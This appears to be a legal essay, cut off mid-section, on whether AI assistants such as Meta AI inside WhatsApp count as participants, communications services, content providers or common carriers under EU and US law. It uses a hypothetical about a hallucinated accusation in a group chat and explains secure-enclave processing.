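# The legal classification of AI assistants in private messaging apps

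## How an AI assistant works inside an encrypted messaging app

In the last few years, the companies behind messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram have added generative AI assistants or allowed others to add them. These assistants write their own replies to messages that users send them in the app. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and says the app has three billion users, calls its assistant Meta AI. WhatsApp users can ask it questions privately, bring it into a group chat, or use it to summarise and redraft messages.

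The law has no settled category for AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps. Communications law developed around businesses that carry messages between people, such as telephone companies, and platform law around businesses that store or display what their users supply. An AI assistant, by contrast, writes messages itself. Statutory definitions determine whether it counts as a participant in the conversation, a service the participants use, or a publisher of its own words. How those definitions apply depends largely on engineering: where a message to the assistant goes, who can read it there, what remains afterwards, and whose software produces the reply.

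### End-to-end encryption

A WhatsApp message between two people passes through the company's servers on its way from the sender to the recipient. End-to-end encryption keeps the company from reading it on the way. The sender's phone scrambles the text, the servers pass on the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it with a secret key that stays on the device. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that nobody outside the conversation should be able to learn anything about the content, not even which letter a message begins with.

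This kind of encryption hides what people write, but much less of the other information about their messages. WhatsApp says on its privacy page that it knows which phone numbers belong to which group, and each group's name, description and picture. It also estimates a user's country or city from their phone number and IP address.

End-to-end encryption relies on the recipient's own device to decrypt messages. This is a problem when the recipient is a large language model, because the powerful ones run in data centres, and in WhatsApp's case the data centres belong to Meta, the company that the encryption is meant to stop from reading messages. Each of the arrangements below handles this problem differently.

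### The direct chat

In a direct chat, one user writes to the assistant in a separate thread. On screen, this looks much like writing to a friend, and the resemblance is growing. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) describes a November test version that puts conversations with Meta AI in the ordinary chat list and lets the user give each one a name and profile photo.

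In an ordinary Meta AI chat, the question leaves the end-to-end encrypted route and reaches Meta's servers in readable form (Christakis and Swire, 2026, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*). A language model there generates the answer, and Meta sends it back. Other cloud chatbots work the same way. WhatsApp tells users that Meta receives what they send, and advises them to send only what they are "comfortable with it remembering".

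Meta also receives information beyond the text. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) describes a March 2026 change to the privacy policy for Ireland. When someone uses the chatbot, Meta now receives usage information and troubleshooting logs in addition to the general location, device and connection data that the policy already listed.

### The group mention

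In a group chat, a member can bring in the assistant by typing "@Meta AI" followed by a question, and everyone in the group sees the reply.

Suppose four friends in a WhatsApp group need somewhere safe to keep their bicycles, and a neighbour, Peter Marsh, has offered his garage. One of them, Tom, tags the assistant and asks whether home insurance usually covers a bicycle kept in someone else's garage, and whether they can trust Peter Marsh, whose street he gives. The reply usefully explains which clause of the policy to look for and suggests asking the insurer for written confirmation. It then says that Marsh was convicted in 2019 of handling stolen bicycles. The model made up this conviction. All four friends read the accusation, but Marsh does not know it exists.

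Meta could read both Tom's question and the reply, which its own model wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, notes that this part of a conversation has no end-to-end encryption and that Meta may use it to train its AI. According to the Indian fact-checking outlet Factly, which consulted WhatsApp's help page, Meta can read only messages that mention the assistant or that someone deliberately shares with it, and cannot see the members' contact details. The assistant therefore had no access to the friends' earlier discussion. Tom gave Marsh's name, and the model added the conviction. Much of platform law depends on this distinction between what a user enters and what a company's system adds.

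Ines, Maya and Jakub made none of these decisions. Only a user can start an exchange with Meta AI, but in a group one member can do so without the others' agreement. Tom could also have shared one of Maya's messages with it. The group can protect itself with Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that blocks mentions of the assistant in a particular chat.

Group mentions may no longer work everywhere. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) collected complaints in September from users whose mentions no longer got replies. WhatsApp had not confirmed any change, and its help pages still listed the feature. An outdated app or the privacy setting could explain the reports. The legal problem would remain even if WhatsApp removed group mentions, because any assistant that answers in front of a group raises it.

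### The private summary and the secure enclave

In a private summary, the assistant processes other people's messages for one reader. Maya comes back to forty unread messages and asks for the gist, or she asks the assistant to soften a reply she has drafted. The result goes only to her phone. Sending these personal messages through Meta's servers in the ordinary way would be hard to defend, because WhatsApp promises that nobody outside the chat can read them.

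One solution is to run the model on the phone. Knodel and colleagues give Apple and Samsung as examples of companies whose AI features can process messages on the device after the phone decrypts them, so the text need not leave the phone. These tools can also involve a different company from the one that carries the message. When an iPhone summarizes a WhatsApp notification, Apple provides the model and Meta carries the message, whereas Meta does both for its own assistant.

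Larger models do not fit on a phone, and for these the industry has turned to the secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a zone inside a server that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, so that data can be unscrambled and processed there while the operating system and the operator's own administrators remain shut out. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Meta's version is Private Processing, and Meta (2025) set out its design in an engineering post. With the details that Christakis and Swire add, a request for a summary goes through these steps:

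1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. The phone connects to Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs. The relay can see the user's internet address but not the request. Meta's gateway handles the scrambled request but does not learn the address.
3. Before it sends any content, the phone asks the server's hardware for cryptographic proof of which software is running in the enclave, and compares the answer with a log that a third party keeps. If the two do not match, the phone sends nothing. Engineers call this check remote attestation.
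4. The phone encrypts the messages that the user has selected, with a temporary key that only the phone and the enclave hold.
5. The model in the enclave writes the summary, the enclave encrypts it and returns it, and the messages disappear from the enclave's memory.

Summaries and writing help are both optional and off by default, according to WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with private message summaries* (2025) and *Get the tone of your message right with private writing help* (2025). The default protects the person who asks, but when Maya switches summaries on, her three friends' messages go to the enclave, and the friends have no say unless the group has turned on Advanced Chat Privacy.

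### Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026 Meta extended the same system to conversations with the assistant itself by introducing Incognito Chat, a direct chat that runs in the enclave. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), no one, including Meta, can read the exchange. Christakis and Swire note that it handles only text and keeps nothing between sessions, so the assistant cannot build on earlier conversations. Meta says the assistant's web searches are not linked to the user's identity.

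Safety checks still run inside the enclave. The model may refuse a request, and separate classifiers (small programs that screen questions and answers for harmful content) may block one. Meta sets the thresholds in advance and never learns when a refusal occurs. Human reviewers see an exchange only if the user reports it.

Ordinary chats remain the default, and a user has to choose Incognito Chat each time. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that in mid-August Meta was still saying the feature would launch in "the coming months". A related feature, Side Chat, will let a user get private help with a conversation from the assistant, which will take into account what the others have written. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) reported in July that WhatsApp was testing it. Tom could use Side Chat to ask about Marsh in the context of the group without the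 group seeing the answer.

### How far to trust the enclave

Private Processing is weaker than encryption between two people because a machine in Meta's own data centre briefly holds the key, which the company never does in an ordinary WhatsApp chat. The user therefore depends on the chip's design, the code in the enclave and the independence of the relay. Christakis and Swire call this "operator-blind processing" and consider it the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on a server.

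Outside specialists have examined the system. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports on a twelve-week review that found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One flaw would have let a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on a server, read protected memory by giving the enclave false information about its hardware. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before the system went into production. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days reviewing the summary feature and confirmed from the source code that the feature retains nothing. It also found that code cannot prevent Meta and the relay company from combining their information, which would end users' anonymity.

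The hardware can also be compromised. Meta acknowledges in its engineering post that researchers "have repeatedly demonstrated the ability to bypass TEE guarantees", and that physical attacks might make a compromised machine look legitimate. One recent attack, TEE.fail, intercepts traffic between a processor and its memory. Such attacks generally require physical access to the machine, which limits outsiders but not Meta, which owns the machines and has promised users that it cannot see their data. Encrypted memory, physical security and the relay (which makes it hard to steer a chosen user to a compromised server) all reduce the risk, but users must still place some trust in Meta as custodian.

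The public log is meant to make up for that by letting outsiders check which software Meta runs. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and 10 had never been set up, TechRepublic reported. This suggests that outsiders could check less at the time than Meta had advertised, though it does not show that Meta could read anything. Courts and regulators should therefore treat "we cannot read it" as a well-supported claim about a particular design, which could change with the next software update, and not as a mathematical fact.

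### The outside assistant

Other companies can also put assistants on WhatsApp through Meta's interface for businesses. The user writes to what looks like a business account. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, a developer page updated in June 2026, describes the message's route. The message travels in encrypted form to the Cloud API, a service that Meta runs on the business's behalf and that holds the business's keys. The Cloud API decrypts the message and forwards it to the business, whose own model writes the answer. The answer returns through the Cloud API, which encrypts it for delivery. Meta keeps messages for at most 30 days and describes itself as a data processor, meaning a company that handles personal data on someone else's instructions.

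If Tom had asked an outside assistant, Meta would have transmitted the accusation against Marsh but not written it. Meta would still have briefly had the text in readable form, and might have stored it for a month. For this reason WhatsApp does not count chats with businesses that use Meta's storage as end-to-end encrypted, and it says so in the chat. Some businesses also let Meta's AI answer their customers, who see the business's name at the top of the chat. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, Meta then receives the chats both to generate the replies and to improve its AI.

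Meta decides who may use this interface and on what terms, which has brought it into conflict with competition authorities. It may be becoming more open to outside software. Mendes (2026), in *WhatsApp will soon let users chat with third-party AI agents*, reported in September that WhatsApp was working on a way to connect up to five AI agents, which are assistants that also carry out tasks. Users who had set up such connections themselves had sometimes lost their accounts. Telegram took the opposite course and has become one of the main places where people give instructions to agents. Its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so an assistant there makes less difference to who can read them. Some of these agents run on the user's own computer, in which case Telegram carries messages between the user and that computer.

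### Participant, service or publisher

The argument for calling the assistant a participant is based on how people use it. Tom addressed it by name, and it answered in the group. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety service, describes bringing Meta AI into a group as "just like adding another participant", and WhatsApp compares messages to the assistant with messages to a person or a business. On this view, Meta received Tom's question because he sent it to Meta, as he might have sent it to a fifth friend. The comparison is weaker for the other members, who did not invite the assistant. Software also cannot hold rights or pay damages, so any fifth participant in law would have to be the company behind the assistant.

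A company would describe the assistant as a service, a tool that friends use while talking to each other, like the search box or the telephone line. "Service" covers several distinct legal categories, including communications service, common carrier, host and search engine. These have little in common except the assumption that the user, or some third person, is the source of the content. Marsh's case is hard to fit into them because no user wrote that he had a conviction.

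The remaining candidate is publisher. On this view, the sentence is Meta's because Meta's system produced it. But no employee chose or saw it, and it would not exist if Tom had not asked. Incognito Chat makes classification harder because, as Christakis and Swire observe, the provider there "originates content it cannot inspect". Encryption between people has no real parallel to this, since the humans at both ends are the authors. Meta would also hold no copy of the accusation, so Marsh would depend on whoever had kept the text on a phone.

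These answers can all be right about different moments of the same conversation. Meta delivers Ines's messages to the others without being able to read them, receives Tom's question, and writes the reply. Classification is hard when a statute requires one label for the whole service, or when two statutes label the same act differently.

The assistant's legal classification affects what Meta may do and what it must do. Meta may normally read Tom's question if it is a party to it, but as an outsider it may need consent, possibly from all four friends. A host can usually wait until someone complains about the accusation, while a publisher is responsible for it from the start. A common carrier has to serve everyone. If the assistant is a separate product tied to a dominant app, Meta may have to make room for rivals, but it owes them much less if the assistant is only a feature. The classification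 also determines which authority Marsh, Maya or a shut-out competitor should write to. In Europe alone, the candidates include telecoms regulators, data protection authorities, competition authorities and the bodies that enforce the newer laws on platforms and AI.

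## Is the assistant an interpersonal communications service under EU telecoms law?

EU telecoms law already covers the apps that carry Meta AI. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and listed WhatsApp and Messenger as number-independent interpersonal communications services. This telecoms category covers services that let people message one another without connecting to the public telephone network. The question is whether Meta AI, which appears in the same list of chats, also belongs in that category.

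The assistant is probably not an interpersonal communications service. But the argument that it is one is stronger than it looks, because of a sentence in the preamble to the EU's telecoms code. Germany's regulator treats chatbots as outside the category but has not addressed that sentence.

### From carrying signals to connecting people

The older EU rules, from 2002, covered services that consisted wholly or mainly in conveying signals, that is, moving data across a network. The EU Court of Justice applied this test to two internet services in June 2019.

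Case C-193/18 concerned Gmail, which Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, wanted Google to register as a telecoms service. Google's servers help to move an email by splitting it into packets and working out where to send it. The Court held that this was not enough to make Gmail a telecoms service, because internet providers and network operators did most of the carrying. The Court reached the opposite result in Case C-142/18, which concerned SkypeOut, a paid feature for ringing ordinary phone numbers from a computer. Skype charged its users and had contracts with the phone companies that completed the calls. It was therefore responsible to its customers for carrying the calls, even though its terms of service disclaimed that responsibility.

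An assistant could not have qualified under this test, because it computes answers rather than conveying signals. By the time of the rulings, however, the EU had already adopted a replacement, the *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018), which member states had to write into national law by the end of 2020. The Code still covers the conveyance of signals but adds a category for services that connect people. According to Recital 15, people had replaced phone calls and text messages with online equivalents, and the drafters wanted to protect them equally, whoever carried the signals. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but cannot override the articles.) Classification now depends on what a service does for its users, so an assistant is no longer excluded just because it does not carry signals.

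### The definition

Article 2(4) of the Code defines an electronic communications service as one that companies normally provide for remuneration over electronic networks, and that belongs to one of three types: internet access, interpersonal communications, or the conveyance of signals. It leaves out "services providing, or exercising editorial control over, content". Article 2(5) then defines the interpersonal type. Such a service

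- is normally provided for remuneration;
- enables a direct, interpersonal and interactive exchange of information over electronic networks;
- does so between a finite number of persons;
- lets the people who start or join the communication determine who receives it; and
- offers this as more than a "minor ancillary feature" of some other service.

Points (6) and (7) divide these services into number-based ones, which connect to numbers in a telephone numbering plan, and number-independent ones, which do not. WhatsApp identifies its users by their phone numbers, but under recital 18, using a number merely as an identifier does not make a service number-based. The same applies to an assistant that people use inside WhatsApp.

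### The argument for the direct chat

Someone who wanted to bring the direct chat under telecoms law would argue as follows:

1. Meta provides the assistant for remuneration, because users pay with their data and attention.
2. The user and the assistant exchange information directly and interactively.
3. The exchange takes place between a finite number of persons, namely the user and Meta, for which the assistant speaks.
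4. The user determines the recipient by opening that thread.
5. The exchange is the whole purpose of the thread, so it is not a minor ancillary feature.
6. The reply is one side of a conversation and not "content" in the sense of Article 2(4).

Remuneration is easy to show. Recital 16 counts personal data as payment, including data the user never actively supplies, such as an IP address, and it also counts exposure to advertising. Incognito Chat is a harder case because Meta cannot read the conversation and a relay hides the user's address. But the Bundesnetzagentur's *Guidance on the classification of number-independent interpersonal telecommunications services* (2025) considers it sufficient that services of the same kind normally earn money, and assistants do so through subscriptions, data or advertising. It also accepts cross-subsidy, citing the Commission's view that Apple is remunerated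 for the free iMessage service through device sales.

The assistant meets the interactivity criterion just as easily, because recital 17 requires only that the recipient of a message can respond. The possible objection that a model which computes a reply does not "exchange" anything in the ordinary sense bears on whether the exchange is interpersonal.

It is less clear whether the user chooses the recipient. Tom can pick Meta AI from his list of chats much as he would pick Maya. But Meta decides what replies in that chat, and a person who opens it has decided to use a service more than to reach someone. A strict reader of Article 2(5) might conclude that the assistant does not qualify for this reason. I do not think the objection is strong enough by itself, because a person who emails a company's general address has no more choice about who answers, and email clearly qualifies.

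The exception for minor ancillary features covers a service of another kind that also lets its users talk to each other. Recital 17 gives the chat channel in an online game as a possible example. The Bundesnetzagentur likewise requires the principal service to be a content service with a communication function attached. The exception therefore gives little help to either side, because WhatsApp is a communications service with an added content function.

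The assistant does not become a telecoms service merely because it comes with one. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court rejected the similar idea that Messenger was only Facebook's chat function. Judging from the objective point of view of end users, the court noted that Messenger had its own mobile app, that people could use it with a deactivated Facebook account, and that Meta promoted separate business tools for it. The case arose under the Digital Markets Act, and Meta did not dispute that Messenger met the definition in the European Electronic Communications Code, so the ruling does not interpret that definition. But it shows that integration with a company's other products does not decide a service's category. Recitals 10 and 11 of the Code support this, as they describe companies that sell a telecoms service alongside a content service, with telecoms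 law covering only the telecoms service.

That leaves persons and content, on which the argument for the direct chat fails.

### Who is the other person?

An exchange is "interpersonal" only if both parties are persons. A language model is not a person in law, so the other party would have to be Meta, a legal person, communicating through its model.

Recital 17 limits interpersonal communications services to exchanges between natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. But it also includes communications involving companies where natural persons act on the company's behalf or "are involved at least on one side of the communication". A user chatting with Meta AI is a natural person on one side, so on a literal reading the chat qualifies even if no human being is present on Meta's side.

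The Bundesnetzagentur takes the opposite view. Under its guidance, communication must generally take place between natural persons at both ends. As an exception, a company can take part if a human represents it, for example when a person writes to a company's mailbox. The guidance expressly excludes communication between a person and a machine, such as a voice assistant or chatbot. It defines chatbots to include both rule-based and AI systems, so Meta AI clearly falls under the exclusion.

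The guidance gives thin reasons for this position, citing recital 17 and the explanatory notes to the German statute. Recital 17 excludes the "exchange of information between machines", such as an electricity meter reporting to a utility, but does not mention a person talking to a machine. The guidance also does not address the recital's second way of admitting companies, which is the one that matters here. The regulator describes the guidance as its current legal understanding and notes that some questions of interpretation are still before the courts. The guidance does not bind courts in Germany or elsewhere in the EU.

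I think the regulator has nevertheless reached the right result, but another part of its guidance gives a better reason. The regulator explains there that a company "provides" a telecoms service only if it provides it to a third party, so an office that runs a video-conferencing server for its own staff is usually outside the law. Article 2(5) is similar, because it describes a service that *enables* an exchange between persons, and a company that enables an exchange normally does so for others. When a customer rings their phone company's helpline over that company's own network, for example, only the line is a telecoms service, although the same company also supplies the advice.

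On this view, the disputed words in recital 17 still have a purpose. Shops, banks and airlines send their customers millions of automatic messages, with a human on one side only. The recital ensures that an email or messaging service remains covered by the Code when it carries these messages, but it does not make the sender such a service.

The other side could answer that the Code's functional approach should keep pace with what people do, and people now ask an assistant questions they would once have phoned a friend to ask. But recital 15 describes people replacing telephony, text messages and email, which are all ways of reaching someone, whereas an assistant replaces the person who would have answered.

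### Is the answer content?

A service that met every element of Article 2(5) could still fall outside telecoms law if it provides content or exercises editorial control over it. Article 2 does not define content, but Recital 7 gives broadcasting, financial services and certain online services as examples. It explains that the exclusion is meant to keep the regulation of networks separate from the regulation of the content they carry.

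The strongest objection to calling an assistant's reply content is that the word suggests something made in advance for an audience, like a television programme. A reply made at Tom's request, for him alone to see, is more like talk. The mention of financial services weakens this objection, because a bank that tells a customer their balance is also answering one person, and the drafters still put that on the content side.

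A second objection is that Meta exercises no editorial control, since no employee chooses the words. That is debatable, because Meta trains the model and, in Incognito Chat, sets the thresholds at which classifiers block a reply. But it hardly matters whether this counts as editorial control, because Article 2(4) excludes services that either provide content or exercise editorial control over it. A company whose system writes the reply and sends it to the user provides that content, whether or not anyone at the company would have approved the wording. This conclusion applies only to telecoms law and does not settle whether Meta is responsible for what the reply says about Peter Marsh.

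The argument that the direct chat is an interpersonal communications service therefore conflicts with itself. The exchange is interpersonal only if Meta is speaking through its model, but then Meta is also supplying the words, and the exclusion concerns services that provide content. The argument could avoid this conflict only if the reply came from neither Meta nor the user, and then there would be no second person in the chat.

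The content exclusion, however, is in point (4), which defines electronic communications services in general, and points (5) and (7) do not repeat it. Other EU laws sometimes use only the narrower definitions. The Digital Markets Act takes its definition of number-independent services from point (7), so a company relying on that Act could argue that the exclusion does not apply there. The outcome would then depend wholly on whether the assistant's exchange is interpersonal.

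### When the assistant joins a group

The group mention looks more like an interpersonal communication, because the chat has four people in it. Tom's question goes to Ines, Maya and Jakub as well as to Meta, and all four people receive the reply. They could discuss or correct it.

The group chat itself is an interpersonal communications service, and Recital 17 expressly names group chats. WhatsApp delivers Tom's question and the assistant's reply in the same thread, and telecoms law covers that delivery. Writing the reply is a separate activity, for the same reasons as in the direct chat, and adding three human recipients does not give the reply a human author.

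Adding the assistant should not take the group chat, or WhatsApp as a whole, out of telecoms law. Read literally, Article 2(4) might make WhatsApp a service providing content once Meta provides content inside it, but then any messaging company could escape its telecoms duties by adding a chatbot. The sensible course is to divide the app by function, as regulators already do. The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance treats open channels and public groups in a messaging app as possible "online platforms" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on intermediaries, while private messaging in the same app remains a telecoms service.

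This division is of little use to Marsh, because telecoms law governs whether the accusation reached the four friends securely but has no rule about whether it was true.

### When another company's assistant answers

The roles are easier to tell apart with an outside assistant, because Meta provides the communications service and the company whose model replies to Tom uses that service. The Code defines a "user" as a natural or legal person who uses or requests a publicly available service, so both Tom and that company fit the definition.

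The Bundesnetzagentur's view causes trouble if applied to each message separately. Suppose Tom asks his insurer about the bicycle, a chatbot answers, and after five messages a human employee takes over. On the strict view, only the second part of the thread is interpersonal communication, although the insurer's account name stays the same and Tom may not notice the change. Tom's protection by the carrier should not depend on this. Article 2(5) allows a better answer because it defines the service by what it *enables*. WhatsApp enables people to exchange messages with people and companies, and it still does so when a particular company uses software to answer.

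When a business lets Meta's own AI answer its customers, Meta both carries the message and writes the reply. This does not change the AI's classification under EU telecoms law, because Meta's model still supplies content at one end of the conversation.

### Summaries, rewriting and translation

When a WhatsApp user asks the assistant to summarise forty unread messages, the interpersonal communication has already taken place, because WhatsApp has delivered her friends' messages. The summary passes only between her phone and a machine. If the model runs on the phone, the summary never leaves it, and it is hard to see any service "via electronic communications networks".

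The best argument for bringing summaries back into the Code is that they are an "associated service", but it relies on a weak comparison with electronic programme guides. Article 2(11) defines an associated service as one that enables or supports the provision of other services over a network or communications service, and its examples include programme guides. A summary helps a reader find their way through a busy chat, a little as a guide helps a viewer find their way through many channels. But a programme guide supports broadcasters, who need viewers to find them, while Maya's summary supports no other provider.

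A tool that rewrites a message before it is sent is not a communications service, and the company behind it does not have editorial control over the message. Suppose Maya drafts a sharp reply, asks for a gentler version, reads it and sends it. She decides whether to accept the wording and who will receive it, so the message is hers and WhatsApp carries it like any other. The tool has supplied some of the words, as a spelling checker or a thesaurus would.

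Translation is different if it happens during delivery. If Jakub writes in Polish, Ines receives English, and neither checks the translation, the software is part of the means by which one person reaches another. Recital 14 offers a parallel from telephony. It counts text relay, in which an intermediary converts between speech and text for a deaf person, as part of a voice communications service. A provider that built translation into delivery would likewise have good reason to treat it as part of its telecoms service, with the security duties that this brings. Although the provider chooses the words that Ines reads, it does so to convey what Jakub said.

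Classification is harder when an agent answers on its user's behalf. If Ines's agent and Jakub's agent arranged a dinner without either person reading the messages, recital 17's "exchange of information between machines" would describe the conversation rather well. WhatsApp's own status would not change, for the reason already given about the insurer. But there would be a good argument that a service built only to let agents talk to each other falls outside the category, even if every agent belonged to a person.

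### The duties, and whether they suit an assistant

If the analysis so far is wrong and an assistant is a number-independent service, its provider has duties that were written for messaging. Examining those duties also tests the analysis, because the classification is less likely to be right if they make little sense for an assistant.

Under recital 18, number-independent services should have duties only where the public interest requires the same rules for all interpersonal services. The Code therefore reserves heavier duties, such as providing access to emergency numbers, for services that use telephone numbers. In Germany, providers of number-independent services need not register with the Bundesnetzagentur, but their duties apply automatically, even if the regulator has not notified them. A company need not be based in Germany, since the availability of its app in a German app store is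 enough to suggest that it provides the service there.

| Duty in Germany | How well it would suit an assistant |
|---|---|
| Security officer, security plan, notice of personal data breaches | Well. Ordinary Meta AI chats reach Meta's servers in readable form, so a breach could expose them. EU data protection law already requires notice of breaches. |
| Customer protection rules | Fairly well, though general EU consumer law on digital services covers assistants in any case. |
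| Data for market monitoring, from services with more than 100,000 active users | Well. Regulators would learn how many people use assistants, and the cost is small. |
| Technical capacity for interception, from 100,000 connected users | Badly. The law was written to let police follow communication between suspects, and here it would expose a person's questions to a machine. |
| Interoperability with other services | Badly. An assistant has no users to connect with one another. |
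| Contribution to the cost of universal telecoms service, at the regulator's discretion | Badly. An assistant neither builds a network nor relies on numbers. |

The telecoms duties that suit an assistant would suit almost any online service that holds sensitive data, and other laws already impose most of them. Duties specific to telecoms, such as interception and interoperability, suit it badly. This supports the view that the assistant belongs in another legal category. Telecoms classification also brings special duties to keep communications confidential, which raise enough difficulties for the assistant to need separate treatment.

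Interception would also conflict with the design of some assistants. Meta could hand over the content of an ordinary Meta AI chat, but it would have to rebuild the system to do so for an Incognito Chat, because it holds neither the key nor a record of the conversation. WhatsApp's encrypted messages between people present the same difficulty, but German law does not exempt encrypted services from the category. The guidance notes that a service can be publicly available even if it uses end-to-end encryption.

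A company might want its assistant in the telecoms category because of interoperability, the ability of one service's users to reach another's. The Code lets regulators impose interoperability on large number-independent services, but only if the Commission has found an appreciable threat to people's ability to reach each other. Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act goes further, obliging a designated gatekeeper to make the basic functions of its messaging service work with another provider's number-independent service, on request and free of charge. If an outside assistant were such a service, its maker could demand a connection to WhatsApp under Article 7 without having to accept Meta's terms for business accounts.

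The claim should fail. The functions listed in Article 7 start with text messages between two individual users, and the article exists so that people on a small messaging service can write to people on a large one. An assistant's maker wants access to WhatsApp's users for its own product. Competition law has tools for that, and they don't require the assistant to be classified as a communications service. But the claim is not absurd, given the second limb of recital 17 and the missing content exclusion in point (7), and a rival with enough at stake might well bring it.

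### What the Digital Networks Act would change

On 21 January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Code with the Digital Networks Act. According to De Luca (2026), in *Digital networks act legislation*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the Act would merge the Code with several other telecoms laws. It would also replace a directive, which each member state writes into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly.

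The categories would change little. According to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Networks Act progress report* (2026), the proposal keeps the core scope of the existing framework. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that number-independent services would remain outside the general authorisation regime, under which telecoms companies notify regulators before they start business. On these terms, an assistant outside the Code today would also be outside the new law.

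The move to a regulation may matter more for assistants than any change in the wording. Germany's exclusion of chatbots now rests on a German statute and its explanatory notes, and another country could interpret its own version of the rules differently. Under a regulation, all 27 member states would apply one text, and a national regulator could no longer rely on its own parliament's intent. Delegations in the Council noted that the proposal relies heavily on implementing acts from the Commission and on guidelines from BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators. Either could settle the status of chatbots for the whole Union. The legislators could also settle it by adding a sentence to the recitals on exchanges between a person and a machine.

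They still have time to do so. The Council's working party examined the definitions on 5 March 2026 and had not finished its first reading of the full text by 2 June. The report on its discussions does not mention assistants. The Parliament's industry committee leads the work there, with Michał Kobosko as rapporteur, the member who steers the text through. If both institutions agree on the law, most of it would apply six months after it enters into force, with transitional periods of up to three years for some provisions, according to JD Supra's *From Telecoms to "Digital Networks"*. Until then, the Code and the national statutes that implement it still apply.

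## Is the assistant, or the app that carries it, a common carrier in the United States?

American law also separates services that carry messages from services that do something else with information, but it attaches heavier duties to carriers. A telephone company is a common carrier, so it must serve everyone on reasonable terms and cannot control what callers say. Information services have no such duties. Meta AI is an information service because it writes its own replies rather than delivering other people's messages. WhatsApp is probably an information service too, though it is a closer case because it exists to deliver other people's messages.

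The classification also affects who can regulate the assistant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telecoms regulator, has little power over information services, so it cannot override state laws about them. An AI company that avoids the duties of a carrier therefore also loses possible federal protection from state laws.

### The test in the case law

Common carriage began with businesses such as ferries and, later, railways, which courts required to serve everyone on reasonable terms. Congress extended the idea to telegraph and telephone companies, and the Communications Act of 1934 put them under the FCC. The Act circularly defines a common carrier as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire", so courts had to work out what the term means.

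The usual test comes from two 1976 decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, both called *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC*. A business is a common carrier if it

- holds itself out as willing to serve all potential users indifferently; and
- lets customers transmit messages of their own design and choosing.

A business that decides case by case whether to deal with a customer, and on what terms, is not making an open offer. The court therefore held that certain mobile radio operators, who could choose their clients, were not common carriers. A common carrier may still serve only a small group, as long as it accepts everyone in that group.

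Meta arguably makes an open offer of Meta AI, because it provides the assistant to WhatsApp users on standard terms and does not negotiate with Tom about whether to answer him. Its classifiers block some requests, but a railway can refuse explosives and still be a carrier. The requirement that customers choose the message is harder to meet, because Tom chose his question about the garage but not the false statement about Peter Marsh's conviction.

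### The statutory definitions

In 1996 Congress added definitions that now matter more than the case-law test. Judge Griffin set them out in the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a federal appeals court decision on broadband:

- **Telecommunications** is the transmission, between points that the user specifies, of "information of the user's choosing", without any change in its form or content between sending and receipt.
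- A **telecommunications service** is the offering of telecommunications to the public for a fee. The law treats its provider as a common carrier, but only to the extent that it provides that service.
- An **information service** is the "offering of a capability" to work with information "via telecommunications". The kinds of work that the statute lists include generating, storing, transforming and retrieving information.

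A service cannot be both a telecommunications service and an information service. But an information service can use telecommunications as a component, since the information has to reach the customer.

A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service, so it can be a carrier in one activity and not in another. WhatsApp's delivery of messages and Meta AI's replies therefore need to be classified separately.

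The words "for a fee" may also matter, because WhatsApp does not charge people for ordinary messages. The European telecoms code expressly treats personal data as payment, but the American definition does not mention data. Meta could argue that a free service is not a common carrier, whatever else it does.

### Why the assistant's reply is not carriage

When Tom mentions the assistant in the group, WhatsApp delivers his question unchanged to Ines, Maya and Jakub. Tom specified the recipients and chose the information. Apart from the fee, this closely matches the definition of telecommunications.

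The assistant's part is different because Tom sent it a question about insurance and a neighbour, and the group received a false accusation and advice about a policy clause. If the reply counts as the delivered version of Tom's question, the content changed completely. If it counts as a new message, Tom did not choose the information in it. WhatsApp carries the reply to the four friends unchanged, but Meta is the sender.

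When someone calls a library with a question, the librarian chooses the answer, and nobody treats the librarian as part of the telephone network. The same reasoning applies to Tom's request, though a defender of carrier status could argue that he chose the reply by asking for it.

The assistant most obviously fits the verb "generating", and it also fits "retrieving" when a request makes it search the web. Both sides in the broadband case agreed that the websites and apps people reach through broadband are information services. The FCC, which was trying to classify broadband itself as telecommunications, included "machine learning capabilities" in its list of examples, and the Sixth Circuit quoted that list with approval.

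Most other uses of an assistant lead to the same result. Summarizing forty messages transforms them. As under the European code, an insurer's chatbot supplies its own content for WhatsApp to carry, and rewriting a draft is separate from delivering it.

Automatic translation is harder to classify. In Europe, there is a good argument that translation built into delivery is part of the communications service. The American definition supports the opposite conclusion, because Ines would receive English when Jakub had sent Polish. That changes the form of the message and probably its content, and "transforming" is one of the listed functions of an information service.

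### How the FCC classified text messages

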